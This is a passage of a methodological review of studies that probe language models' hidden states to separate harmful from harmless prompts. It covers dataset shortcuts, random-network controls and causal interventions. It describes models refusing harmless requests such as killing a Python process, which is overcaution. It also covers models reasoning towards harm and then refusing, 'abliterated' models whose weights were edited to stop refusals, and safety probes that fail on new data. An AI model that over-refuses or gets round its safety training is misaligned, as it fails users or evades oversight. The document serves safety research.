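Another control keeps the prompts and labels but replaces the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers used standard analyses to test many places in the salmon's brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found parts that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures.

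The counterpart in the paper is a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing. A simple probe on its hidden states still predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. The paper then compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly weighted copies, using 1,000 sentences. Its test calculates:

- p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

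With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The trained BERT scored far above chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish it from the random networks at any layer.

A probe can classify text using a network with random weights because the network still gives each word its own list of numbers, and traces of those numbers survive the random layers. The probe can learn that traces of "terrible" go with negative reviews. Similarly, it could learn that traces of "bomb" go with harmful prompts, although the network has no concept of harm.

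The comparison with random networks measures how much training adds to the information already present in the words. The paper does not conclude that the trained model lacks that information. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. A modern chat model might easily beat them at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but Khatri and colleagues compared their probe only with guard models, so their results do not show by how much.

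### From separation to explanation

Suppose a finding passes all these checks. To explain why a model refused "How do I kill a Python process?", a researcher still needs four premises:

1. The hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts lie on opposite sides of a boundary, with this request on the harmful side.
2. The difference between the two sides is harm.
3. The model's later layers use that difference.
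4. Their use of it produces the refusal.

Only the first claim is an observation. Each of the other three can be false even when all the claims before it are true, though researchers often treat them as if they followed from the first.

If the harmful prompts contain more violent verbs than the harmless ones, for example, the boundary could separate prompts by vocabulary rather than harm. The Python request would then fall on the harmful side because it contains "kill". Testing this requires prompts that vary wording and harm independently.

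Later layers may not use a difference that a probe finds easily. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, but the rest of the model uses only b and refuses whenever b is above zero. A probe on a would classify every prompt correctly, but changing a would never change a reply. If b also tends to be positive for harmful prompts, the probe would predict most refusals too.

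Later layers may use the difference between harmful and harmless prompts for something other than refusing. They might use it to make the tone more serious, while the refusal depends on an instruction in the system prompt. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the model's replies change.

Uncertainty about these premises compounds. Someone who is sure of the first and gives each of the other three an 80% chance, assuming those before it are true, should give the whole explanation about a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

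Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate the same gap. If hidden states at some layer predict whether a model refuses, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the hidden states and the refusal. The researcher in this example has stronger evidence than most safety studies do, because the labels record what the model did. A probe trained on people's labels of harm has not yet been connected to the model's refusals.

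### A toolkit that blames too little separation, and too much

*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that tests how safely models behave and examines their hidden states. Its separation score is the distance between the mean hidden states of safe and harmful examples. Mistral-Small-24B had a separation score of only 1.89 and scored just 26.74% on the Flames safety benchmark. Zhang and colleagues write that low separability "directly contributes to systematic failures in safety defense". They add that changing prompts or thresholds cannot fix the root cause, and that developers should retrain such models to push the two groups apart.

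The score of 1.89 leaves out the spread of each group, so it cannot support Zhang and colleagues' inference that the groups overlap too much for either a flat or a curved boundary to divide them. Two tight groups 1.89 apart would be perfectly separable. A probe tested on held-out prompts would have shown whether these groups were separable.

The toolkit's documentation marks a higher separation score as better. Yet Gemma-3-27B, with a score of 2,998.57, did poorly on some tests, including 39.87% on MedHallu, which concerns false medical statements. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to excessive separation, which they say leaves the model unable to judge borderline cases, and conclude that too little and too much separation are both harmful. They could be right, but they did not specify a healthy range before looking at the results, so a poor result at either extreme would have fitted their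 theory.

Gemma's score is also nearly 1,600 times Mistral's. Much of that difference may come from the size of the numbers in each model's hidden states, since a plain distance does not correct for scale.

Even a better score would not test the causal claim, because the models come from different companies and differ in size and training, any of which could affect both separation and safety. Zhang and colleagues did not change the separation in one model and measure the effect on its behaviour. They do acknowledge that internal structure need not control behaviour when they discuss GLM-4.5-Air, which had unusually distinct sets of neurons for fairness and privacy but a mediocre safety score. They suggest that this distinctness had not yet fully translated into constraints on behaviour. The same could be true of any separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

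### Plots offered as an explanation of mismatched reasoning

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, study models whose chain of thought and final answer conflict on safety. Most often, the model reasons towards helping with a harmful request and then refuses it in the answer. To find out why, they recorded last-layer hidden states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, just before the reasoning and just before the answer. They made PCA plots of the states and measured the distances between the class means within the plots.

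| Model | Distance before reasoning | Distance before answer | Reasoning and answer disagree (StrongReject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 18.63 | 49.61 | 23.64% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 8.48 | 59.11 | 26.20% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.22 | 64.06 | 0.00% |

In all three models, the groups are further apart before the answer. The main text says that this kind of gap "directly explains" the disagreement, but the appendix with the plots calls it a possible explanation, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

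The plots are reasonable evidence that the groups differ more at the answer stage. PCA does not use the labels, so the separation does not come from the ease of fitting a boundary in 4,096 dimensions. But Zhou and colleagues fitted one PCA to the states from both stages, so the two plotted directions may mainly capture the difference between the stages and the large differences at the answer stage. They could miss a smaller but consistent difference before reasoning.

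They also compared pairs of prompts using all the dimensions, and found that the states of harmful and harmless prompts were much less similar before the answer than before reasoning. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of plot. The groups could still be separable before reasoning, because even a small difference can be enough for a boundary if it is consistent.

The explanation also predicts more disagreement when the gap between the stages is larger, but GPT-oss-20B does not fit this. Its distance grows more than fourfold, compared with less than threefold for R1-Llama-8B, yet its reasoning and answers never disagreed on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. They disagreed on 5.8% of the harmful requests in another dataset, still far less than the roughly 20% to 22% for the other two models.

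The way Zhou and colleagues obtained the answer-stage states is a bigger problem. They placed the marker that begins the answer directly after the one that begins the reasoning, which forced the model to skip its reasoning. The plots therefore compare two ways of starting a reply. They contain no example of the disagreement they are meant to explain, where the model has reasoned towards helping but is about to refuse.

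The study's proposed remedy does not depend on the plots. Zhou and colleagues trained models with rewards for safe reasoning as well as safe answers. After this training, DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recognised the harm and acted on it in 75.1% of chains of thought when an attacker supplied the start of the reasoning. The figure was 57.8% after training that rewarded only safe answers. The difference is good evidence for the training method, whether or not separation explains the original fault.

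### Why the plots are convincing

A typical plot of hidden states shows harmful prompts as red dots and harmless prompts as blue. Only the positions of the dots come from the model. The researcher chose the categories, labelled the prompts and coloured the dots. Two visible groups therefore don't establish that the model sorts prompts into these categories, though readers tend to conclude that it does.

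The same positions could support other explanations. Suppose the harmful prompts in a plot are mostly short commands and the harmless ones mostly long questions. If the researcher coloured the dots by length, or by whether the prompt ended in a question mark, the groups might look just as clear. A reader who saw the dots coloured by length would conclude that the model sorts prompts by length. Joshi and colleagues mention a similar risk in topic modelling, a method that groups texts by vocabulary, where people's labels can make arbitrary clusters seem meaningful.

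Plots drawn along a probe's own direction are even less reliable if they show the prompts that trained it. Suppose a researcher labels 200 prompts "heads" or "tails" by coin toss. If the prompts are in general position in 4,096 dimensions, the researcher can choose probe weights that send every "heads" prompt to one point and every "tails" prompt to another. The plot would show perfect separation even though the labels have nothing to do with the prompts.

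The language around the plots adds to their effect. Khatri and colleagues ask whether the model "already" knows when content is harmful, and a high probe score seems to show that it does. But "knows" suggests that the model has the category and acts on it, which covers the last three premises. Labelling the plot "prompts that our annotators called harmful" would be more accurate, though less striking. Researchers could also publish the same plot coloured by length, topic and source dataset, so that readers can see whether harm separates the points better than these do.

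## Whether the two groups differ in harm or only in wording

Harmful and harmless prompts can form separate groups in a model's hidden states for reasons unrelated to harm. Researchers usually take the two kinds of prompt from different datasets, so the groups may also differ in vocabulary, sentence form or punctuation. Two studies from 2026 examined how well the separation holds on new prompts and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

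### Probes that fail on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. On other prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98%.

They then took probes trained on harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three unfamiliar datasets. These are the percentages of correct labels for two of the models:

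| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

For all seven models, accuracy was 56 to 99 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar harmful datasets than on familiar data. The last probe in the table came close to labelling everything harmless. A probe that did so would score 0% on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, and 100% on Dolly.

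Sentence form may explain part of the failure. The probes learned from harmless instructions and harmful questions, so they may treat instructions as harmless, and AdvBench consists of instructions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly contains many questions and the probes labelled most of it harmless.

Wang and colleagues also trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which use only the text and count how often each word or short phrase appears in harmful and harmless training prompts. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%, so vocabulary is enough to tell the datasets apart. This does not prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, since two classifiers can agree for different reasons. But probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, so the probes did not need anything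 the model computes in later layers.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

A more direct test changes the content of a prompt but keeps its form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to have harmless content but the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should label the rewritten prompts harmless. The probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and datasets.

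GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, using different phrases and sentence structures. The probes now labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless. For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, the probe flagged these shares of prompts:

| | Original form | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | about 99% | not tested |
| Harmless content | 79% | 4% |

Changing the form of the harmless prompts had a much larger effect than replacing the harmful content. But there is no result for paraphrased harmful requests. The probe must have responded to content as well as form if it still flagged those requests, but it must have relied almost entirely on form if it missed most of them.

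The rewrites are also questionable. GPT-4o had instructions to replace harmful words with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar, including an example that changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A reader could take that for a misspelled or disguised request. Paraphrasing may have removed such oddities along with the original form, which would make the prompts look more harmless for a second reason.

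Another limitation is that the probes' training data contained no harmless prompts in this form. Training a probe finds whatever difference best separates the examples, and here a rule based on form worked almost perfectly. The hidden states may also contain information about harm that the probes did not need. Researchers could check this by adding some of the rewrites to the training data as harmless examples and testing the probe on rewrites from another dataset.

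Single words also affected the probes' results. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in the harmless half of XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process.

### What the models do when asked directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious, telling them to answer only "Yes" or "No". On HarmBench the models were right 96.5% to 99.5% of the time. Probes trained on other datasets had detected 2% to 30.5% of these prompts in the same three models. The models also did well on AdvBench and on both harmless datasets.

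For most HarmBench prompts, the hidden state lay on the harmless side of the probe's boundary, yet the model still answered "Yes". Explaining those answers by saying that the hidden states lay on the harmful side would therefore be unfaithful. The probe found a difference between its training datasets, but nothing shows that the model used that difference.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use this understanding. Their evidence does not fully support this. The models could have answered correctly just by reacting to words such as "bomb", which are common in AdvBench and rare in Alpaca. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have tested this, but the reported results cover only the original datasets. The direct question also changes the input. A model may determine whether a request is malicious only when asked, in which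 case the information might be missing from the hidden states the probes used.

### A direction that works on new datasets

Llorente-Saguer (2026) got much better results on unfamiliar data in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. The study covers 12 small models, three from each of four families: a base model, which has had no chat training, a chat model, and an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, with weights edited to stop it refusing.

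Instead of using the last token, Llorente-Saguer took the highest value that each number in the hidden state reached at any token of the prompt. If a prompt had three tokens with the states (1, 5), (4, 2) and (0, 3), the result would be (4, 5). The simplest way to find a direction is then to subtract one average from another:

- direction = mean state of 100 harmful prompts − mean state of 100 harmless prompts

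The numbers in the direction are weights for scoring each prompt, as in a linear probe. A refined version adjusts the direction so that the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one in as many pairs as possible.

All 200 of these prompts came from AdvBench and Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer first removed the punctuation at the end of every prompt. Every AdvBench prompt had ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts, so a classifier that checked only for a full stop had an AUROC above 0.99.

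Full stops may also have affected the results of Wang and colleagues' test, if the rewritten AdvBench prompts kept them. They can't fully explain the results, because HarmBench prompts have no final punctuation and the probes flagged rewritten HarmBench prompts about as often as rewritten AdvBench prompts.

With the punctuation removed, the refined direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 over the 12 models, and no model scored below 0.970. It also worked on datasets that played no part in fitting it:

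| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

If the direction mainly responded to alarming words, XSTest's harmless prompts, which are full of such words, should be harder to separate from harmful prompts than ordinary Alpaca instructions are. In the XSTest column, they were slightly easier to separate, which is evidence against a simple reliance on trigger words. Sentence form could still have helped, because most XSTest prompts are short questions and the AdvBench prompts are instructions. XSTest also contains 200 harmful prompts that match the harmless ones in vocabulary and form, but Llorente-Saguer did not use them, and did not compare the direction with a classifier based on word counts.

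The refined direction also makes many errors despite its high AUROC. With the cut-off set to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 79.7% of the harmful ones on average. At these rates, if a service received 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 were harmful, the direction would catch 797 harmful messages, miss 203, and wrongly flag 990 harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30.4% of the harmful ones at this cut-off. So even when two groups of prompts look well separated, many harmful prompts can score no higher than some harmless ones.

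### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of layer and token probably explains little of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' probes failed in much the same way at the first, middle and last layers. Llorente-Saguer also tried the last token on the four chat models and got a mean AUROC of 0.972 for plain prompts and 0.993 for prompts with the usual chat markers. Model size does not seem decisive either, since the results held for one family up to 9 billion parameters.

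The training data probably matters more. Llorente-Saguer fitted the direction on AdvBench and tested it on HarmBench, which has a similar style. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that safety datasets of this kind contain unusually many words with negative connotations, such as "steal", and that AdvBench and HarmBench both contain many near-duplicate requests. A direction could transfer between them because of this shared style. Wang and colleagues trained on harmful questions instead, so their probes had to generalise to data less like their training data.

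The studies also measured success differently. Wang and colleagues counted correct labels at a fixed cut-off, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a probe flags prompts that score above 0.5. On a new dataset, it gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three harmless ones 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. It flags none of the harmful prompts, yet its AUROC is a perfect 1. A shift like this could explain some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found. The harmless rewrites might also have scored lower than the originals while staying above the cut-off.

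Shifts like this do happen. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and set the cut-off to catch 90% of its harmful prompts. At the same cut-off, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos used both halves of XSTest, so alarming words appeared in both harmful and harmless training prompts. The probes were tested on types of prompt missing from their training data. Their mean AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The best text-only classifier, which used short character sequences, reached 0.728.

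The probes therefore detected something that the text classifier missed, but it may not have been harm. A text classifier trained on a few hundred prompts can learn that "murder" and "kill" are related only if both words appear often enough in those prompts. A language model has learned this relationship from billions of sentences, and its hidden states reflect it. Part of the probes' advantage could come from this knowledge of vocabulary.

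Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts designed to sound harmful. The probes' AUROC was between 0.669 and 0.840, which is 0.03 to 0.20 above the text classifier's 0.640. When Tsatsos replaced the harmless OR-Bench prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions but kept the same probes and harmful prompts, the probes' AUROC rose to between 0.944 and 0.998.

A near-perfect score can therefore depend on the choice of harmless prompts. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful. These results partly support Wang and colleagues' finding about trigger words, but their broader claim that probes learn only superficial patterns looks too strong.

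### Datasets that reveal the label

Researchers can also train a probe on all but one of a group of datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The harmful prompts include direct requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and malicious instructions hidden in emails or other documents. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training.

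A second classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy, using only the hidden state. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to label the prompt. For example, a collection of Enron company emails contained only harmless examples, so a probe could do well on it by labelling business emails as harmless. The fall in performance also occurred on datasets that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so this shortcut is not the only cause.

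The probe's results varied widely between datasets. When each dataset was left out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. This suggests that Llorente-Saguer's good result on HarmBench and Wang and colleagues' poor one could both be correct, since AUROC can be high even when many harmful prompts score below a fixed cut-off.

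Fomin also removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets. The probe's accuracy on unfamiliar data fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 points after removing random directions. If the 16 directions had carried only irrelevant information, removing them should have improved accuracy. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap with information about its harmfulness, and researchers can't simply remove one without affecting the other.

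Some shortcuts come from the way researchers assemble a test. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that item numbers in their earlier test prompts were correlated with the labels. Their other probes, however, reached an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886 on externally labelled prompts, against 0.607 for word counts. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a similar problem in tests of AI agents. A probe could distinguish a banner of scrambled, meaningless text from a clean input as easily as it could distinguish a banner with malicious instructions, so it may have detected only that a banner was present.

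### Matching the prompts

Probes that classify a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe have an additional shortcut. Some prompts lead to unsafe replies more often than others, so a classifier can predict better than chance from the prompt alone whether the reply is unsafe. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured this on two datasets with human safety labels. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole texts, from two small Qwen chat models and two models built to compare sentences. A simple classifier did this with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83.

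Kadadekar then kept only prompts that had both safe and unsafe replies. The AUROC of a classifier that saw only the prompt fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on one dataset and to exactly 0.5 on the other. In the second dataset, each prompt had one safe and one unsafe reply, so the classifier had to give both the same score.

The matched replies themselves still contained some information about safety. The direction from the average embedding of unsafe replies to that of safe ones had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.62 on the first dataset and 0.67 to 0.74 on the second. A classifier that used 12 features of style, such as length and punctuation, reached 0.56 and 0.64. The embeddings did better than the style classifier, but by a much smaller margin than an unmatched test might suggest.

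Matching is harder for prompts, because the same prompt cannot be both harmful and harmless. XSTest comes close by pairing similar requests. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) instead filters 161,430 harmful prompts, repeatedly keeping the half that a word-count classifier is least able to distinguish from harmless ones. This removes most differences in vocabulary, but the two groups can still differ in ways that word counts don't capture, such as word order. The filter also leaves an unusual selection of harmful prompts, so a probe might perform differently on ordinary ones.

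### Two directions in one layer

Even a probe that separates prompts by harm may not have found the feature the model uses. On the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared the direction fitted on the highest values across tokens with one fitted on the last token at the same layer. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, and each still worked well on the type of input used to fit the other.

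For example, suppose every harmful prompt has the state (1, 1) and every harmless prompt has (−1, −1). Either number alone separates the groups perfectly, although the two numbers correspond to directions at right angles.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the saved states and fitted new directions to what was left. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for the last token but changed by no more than 0.02 for the highest values across tokens. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to how the researcher reads the hidden states, and does not isolate the feature the model uses. The test changed only the saved states, so it could not show how either direction affects the model's output.

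The groups also stayed separate in abliterated models, which had been modified to stop refusing, and in base models, which had no safety training. Llorente-Saguer reports that AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between the abliterated models and the original chat models, although the study's results for individual models differ by up to 0.007. The base models scored between 0.970 and 0.987. The study did not record what any of these models replied. But if an abliterated model answers the question about the Python process while its hidden state still lies in the harmful group, being in that group can't be enough to cause a refusal.

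## Whether the separated signal predicts what the model does

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may not predict how the model responds. Hidden states stay separable even in models modified to stop refusing. To test whether a signal predicts behaviour, researchers have to compare it with the model's responses, and the result depends on which outcome they measure.

### Harmful requests, refusals and unsafe responses

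Studies of safety classification often mix up three outcomes: the request is harmful, the model refuses, and the response is unsafe. They can occur in several combinations:

| Request | Response | Harmful request | Refusal | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | Declines | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do I kill a person? | Describes a method | Yes | No | Yes |
| How do I kill a person? | Garbled or irrelevant text | Yes | No | No |
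| How do I kill a Python process? | Declines | No | Yes | No |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Gives the command | No | No | No |

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares English with four languages that have less training text. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average rate of harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the other languages because the models were less capable, not because they were more cautious. Estimated refusals stayed near 25%, while failures to produce a proper answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

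Li and colleagues give an example in which a harmful request gets a safe response. A user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model replies, "I can't fulfill that request." Two probes score the request from the model's hidden states, both correctly. The probe for harmful requests gives it 0.998, and the probe for unsafe responses gives it 0.069.

The score of 0.998 concerns only the request, so it would fit equally well if the model had written the scene. The score of 0.069 correctly predicts a safe response, but not specifically a refusal, since a request for a soup recipe should also score low.

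A probe that detects only whether a request is harmful can appear to predict the model's behaviour, because unsafe responses mostly follow harmful requests. Suppose a test contains 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, and the model gives 49 unsafe responses, all to harmful requests. A probe that scores every harmful request 1 and every harmless request 0 cannot distinguish the 49 harmful requests that received unsafe responses from the other 451. But each of the 49 outranks the 500 harmless requests and ties with the other 451 harmful ones. If ties count as half, the probe's AUROC for unsafe responses is (500 + 451/2)/951, or 0.76. Among the harmful requests alone, the AUROC is 0.5.

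### Eleven checks for a safety probe

In their audit, Li and colleagues applied eleven checks to probes on four families of chat models. Eight of the checks concern prediction, two concern causes, and one measures how well the probes withstand deliberate interference.

| Check | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples represent the intended concept | Partial: 4 of 22 tests failed |
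| Layer | The chosen layer is in the middle or later part of the model | Passed |
| Wording | Rewording lowers AUROC by less than 0.15 | Passed |
| Transfer | AUROC is at least 0.75 on kinds of harm left out of training | Passed |
| Length | Matching texts by length changes AUROC by at most 0.05 | Partial |
| Real conversations | AUROC is at least 0.70 | Partial: passed on 4 of 8 datasets, the rest untested |
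| Input only | The probe beats a classifier that uses only the initial word representations by at least 0.10 | Passed |
| Shuffled labels | AUROC falls to between 0.45 and 0.55 | Passed |
| Interference | No threshold | Reported only |
| Agreement | Three ways of intervening rank prompts similarly by size of effect | Failed on all four families |
| Specificity | Removing the probe's direction leaves other abilities intact | Partial: one family passed, one failed, two untested |

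The team added some of these checks after its own mistakes. In one case, a program loaded placeholder strings instead of real examples, so a probe reached a perfect AUROC just by detecting the placeholders.

A probe can also pass a check that should have caught a fault. The probes passed the wording check, but they could still have used the item numbers as a shortcut, because these correlated with the labels in the older prompts and the rewording did not remove them. In the stress test, small deliberate changes to the hidden states reversed the original probes' rankings.

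### How the comparison changes the result

To decide whether a probe is worth using, Li and colleagues subtract the AUROC of another method from the probe's:

- advantage = AUROC(probe) − AUROC(comparator)

Across 60 combinations of model, scenario and training run, the probes' average advantage was only 0.027. They did better in 25 comparisons, worse in 22 and about the same in 13. The largest average advantage, 0.385, came from a scenario that presented requests either as part of a test or as ordinary use. There, the probes were compared with a program that searched responses for 16 patterns typical of refusals. This program was easy to beat because its AUROC on the chat models was between 0.312 and 0.487, worse than guessing.

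Against guard models, most of the advantage disappeared. These are the average AUROCs in the same scenario:

| Outcome | Probe | Highest score from three guard models | Best single guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| Unsafe response | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.842 |

The probe was slightly better at detecting harmful requests and no better at detecting unsafe responses. These small differences are uncertain, because Li and colleagues chose the best probe design and the best single guard model after seeing the results.

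Two other comparisons show that a probe's advantage can be misleading. An early analysis reversed the scores of one judge, a language model that labels texts as safe or unsafe. The judge's AUROC appeared to be 0.150, which gave the probe on Qwen3-8B an advantage of 0.818. Correcting the scores raised the judge's AUROC to 0.938 and reduced the probe's advantage to 0.030. In a scenario that changed the model's persona, the probes had an average advantage of 0.204. But on Llama, response length alone predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.728 for the probe.

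The older data also have some requests in both the training and test sets, so a probe could have memorised them.

### Predicting the response from the prompt

Li and colleagues then ran a separate study that fixed these problems. They gave every prompt the same item number. Because the 1,000 prompts contained only 700 distinct requests, they also kept all copies of a request together in either the training or the test data. They trained new linear probes to predict, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, whether the response would be unsafe. A response counted as unsafe if at least three of four judge models labelled it unsafe.

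| Model | Unsafe responses | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

The last column is the most informative because a probe that detected only harmfulness, like the invented one above, would score 0.5 there. These probes scored much higher, so the hidden states contain information about how the model will respond before it writes anything. The exact figures are less certain because three of the models gave only about 50 unsafe responses each. For Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval for all requests runs from 0.807 to 0.947.

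Even this level of accuracy does not show what the probe detects. Suppose Llama refuses nearly every request for violent content but often helps with misleading advertisements. A probe that detected the topic would predict unsafe responses well, even if the model's processing of the topic did not affect its refusals. Comparing the probe with a text classifier trained on the same response labels would help rule this out, but Li and colleagues compared their new probes with word counts only on outside data.

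The labels are another limitation because judge models can share errors, and a probe trained on their labels will learn to predict those errors too. For example, if all four judges accepted any answer that opened with a warning, the probe would learn which requests produce warnings. Li and colleagues withdrew an earlier agreement figure because they could not recover the human labels behind it, so only models' judgements support the response labels.

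The test on outside data, in which the probes scored 0.873 to 0.886 and word counts 0.607, covered harmful requests but not responses. It used 400 safe and 400 unsafe prompts from Aegis 2.0, the dataset behind the word-highlighting guard's results. Because the safe and unsafe prompts came from the same dataset, the probes could not score well just by telling two datasets apart. Li and colleagues also fixed the probes and the word-count classifier before scoring the new prompts. This is good evidence that the probes recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The size of their lead is harder to interpret, since the word-count classifier learned its vocabulary from only 700 distinct requests.

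### Three interventions that disagree

A signal can predict a response without helping to cause it. Li and colleagues therefore compared three ways of estimating how much a change in the hidden states affects the output:

- Steering moves a hidden state along the probe's direction and measures how the output changes.
- Attribution patching estimates the effect of copying in a state from another run. It uses gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes, so it does not have to carry out every copy.
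- Distributed alignment search learns a direction along which exchanging values between two runs changes the output as expected.

Each method gives every prompt an effect size. Li and colleagues required every pair of methods to have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 across prompts. The correlation between steering and distributed alignment search ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, depending on the model. Attribution patching was almost uncorrelated with either (−0.20 to 0.05), so all four model families failed the check.

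The hidden states may still affect the response despite this failure. In a separate analysis, interventions changed refusal rates by 70.8 percentage points on Llama and 45.8 on Gemma, yet both models still failed the agreement check. The threshold of 0.6 is a working choice that nobody has calibrated against cases with a known cause. Attribution patching is an approximation and may be inaccurate here. The partial agreement between the other two methods is weaker support than it seems, because both move states along a single direction.

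The specificity check is similarly hard to interpret. It requires that removing the probe's direction not damage unrelated abilities. Llama passed, with accuracy on school mathematics problems rising from 76% to 81%. Qwen3-8B failed, with accuracy falling from 25% to 22%, but the test had 100 problems, so the drop was only three answers and could easily be chance.

The audit therefore supports a claim about prediction much better than one about causation. The agreement check provides no evidence that the probe's signal causes refusals, but it is too coarse to rule that out.

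### Languages in which models detect harm but do not refuse

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in another language. The model may fail to detect the harm in the other language, or it may detect the harm but still not refuse.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) examined this in three chat models and 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by the amount of training text available. The study paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and trained separate probes for each language to tell them apart. In the top three tiers, which include Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85, yet the models still answered many harmful requests in third-tier languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the probes were close to chance in the later layers, so the models may not represent the harm at all in those languages.

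To explain the missing refusals, Ifebi and colleagues took the direction from the average state of English requests the model answered to the average state of those it refused. In their account, the model refuses a request when the request's state passes a fixed level along this direction. Harmful requests in the lower tiers often fell short of that level.

Suppose harmful English requests score 5 on such a scale and harmless ones score 1, while harmful Turkish requests score 3 and harmless ones score 0. A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in both languages, with an AUROC of 1. If the model refuses only above 4, it will refuse the harmful requests in English and answer them in Turkish. Separability depends on the gap between the two groups, so it doesn't show whether harmful requests score high enough for the model to refuse them.

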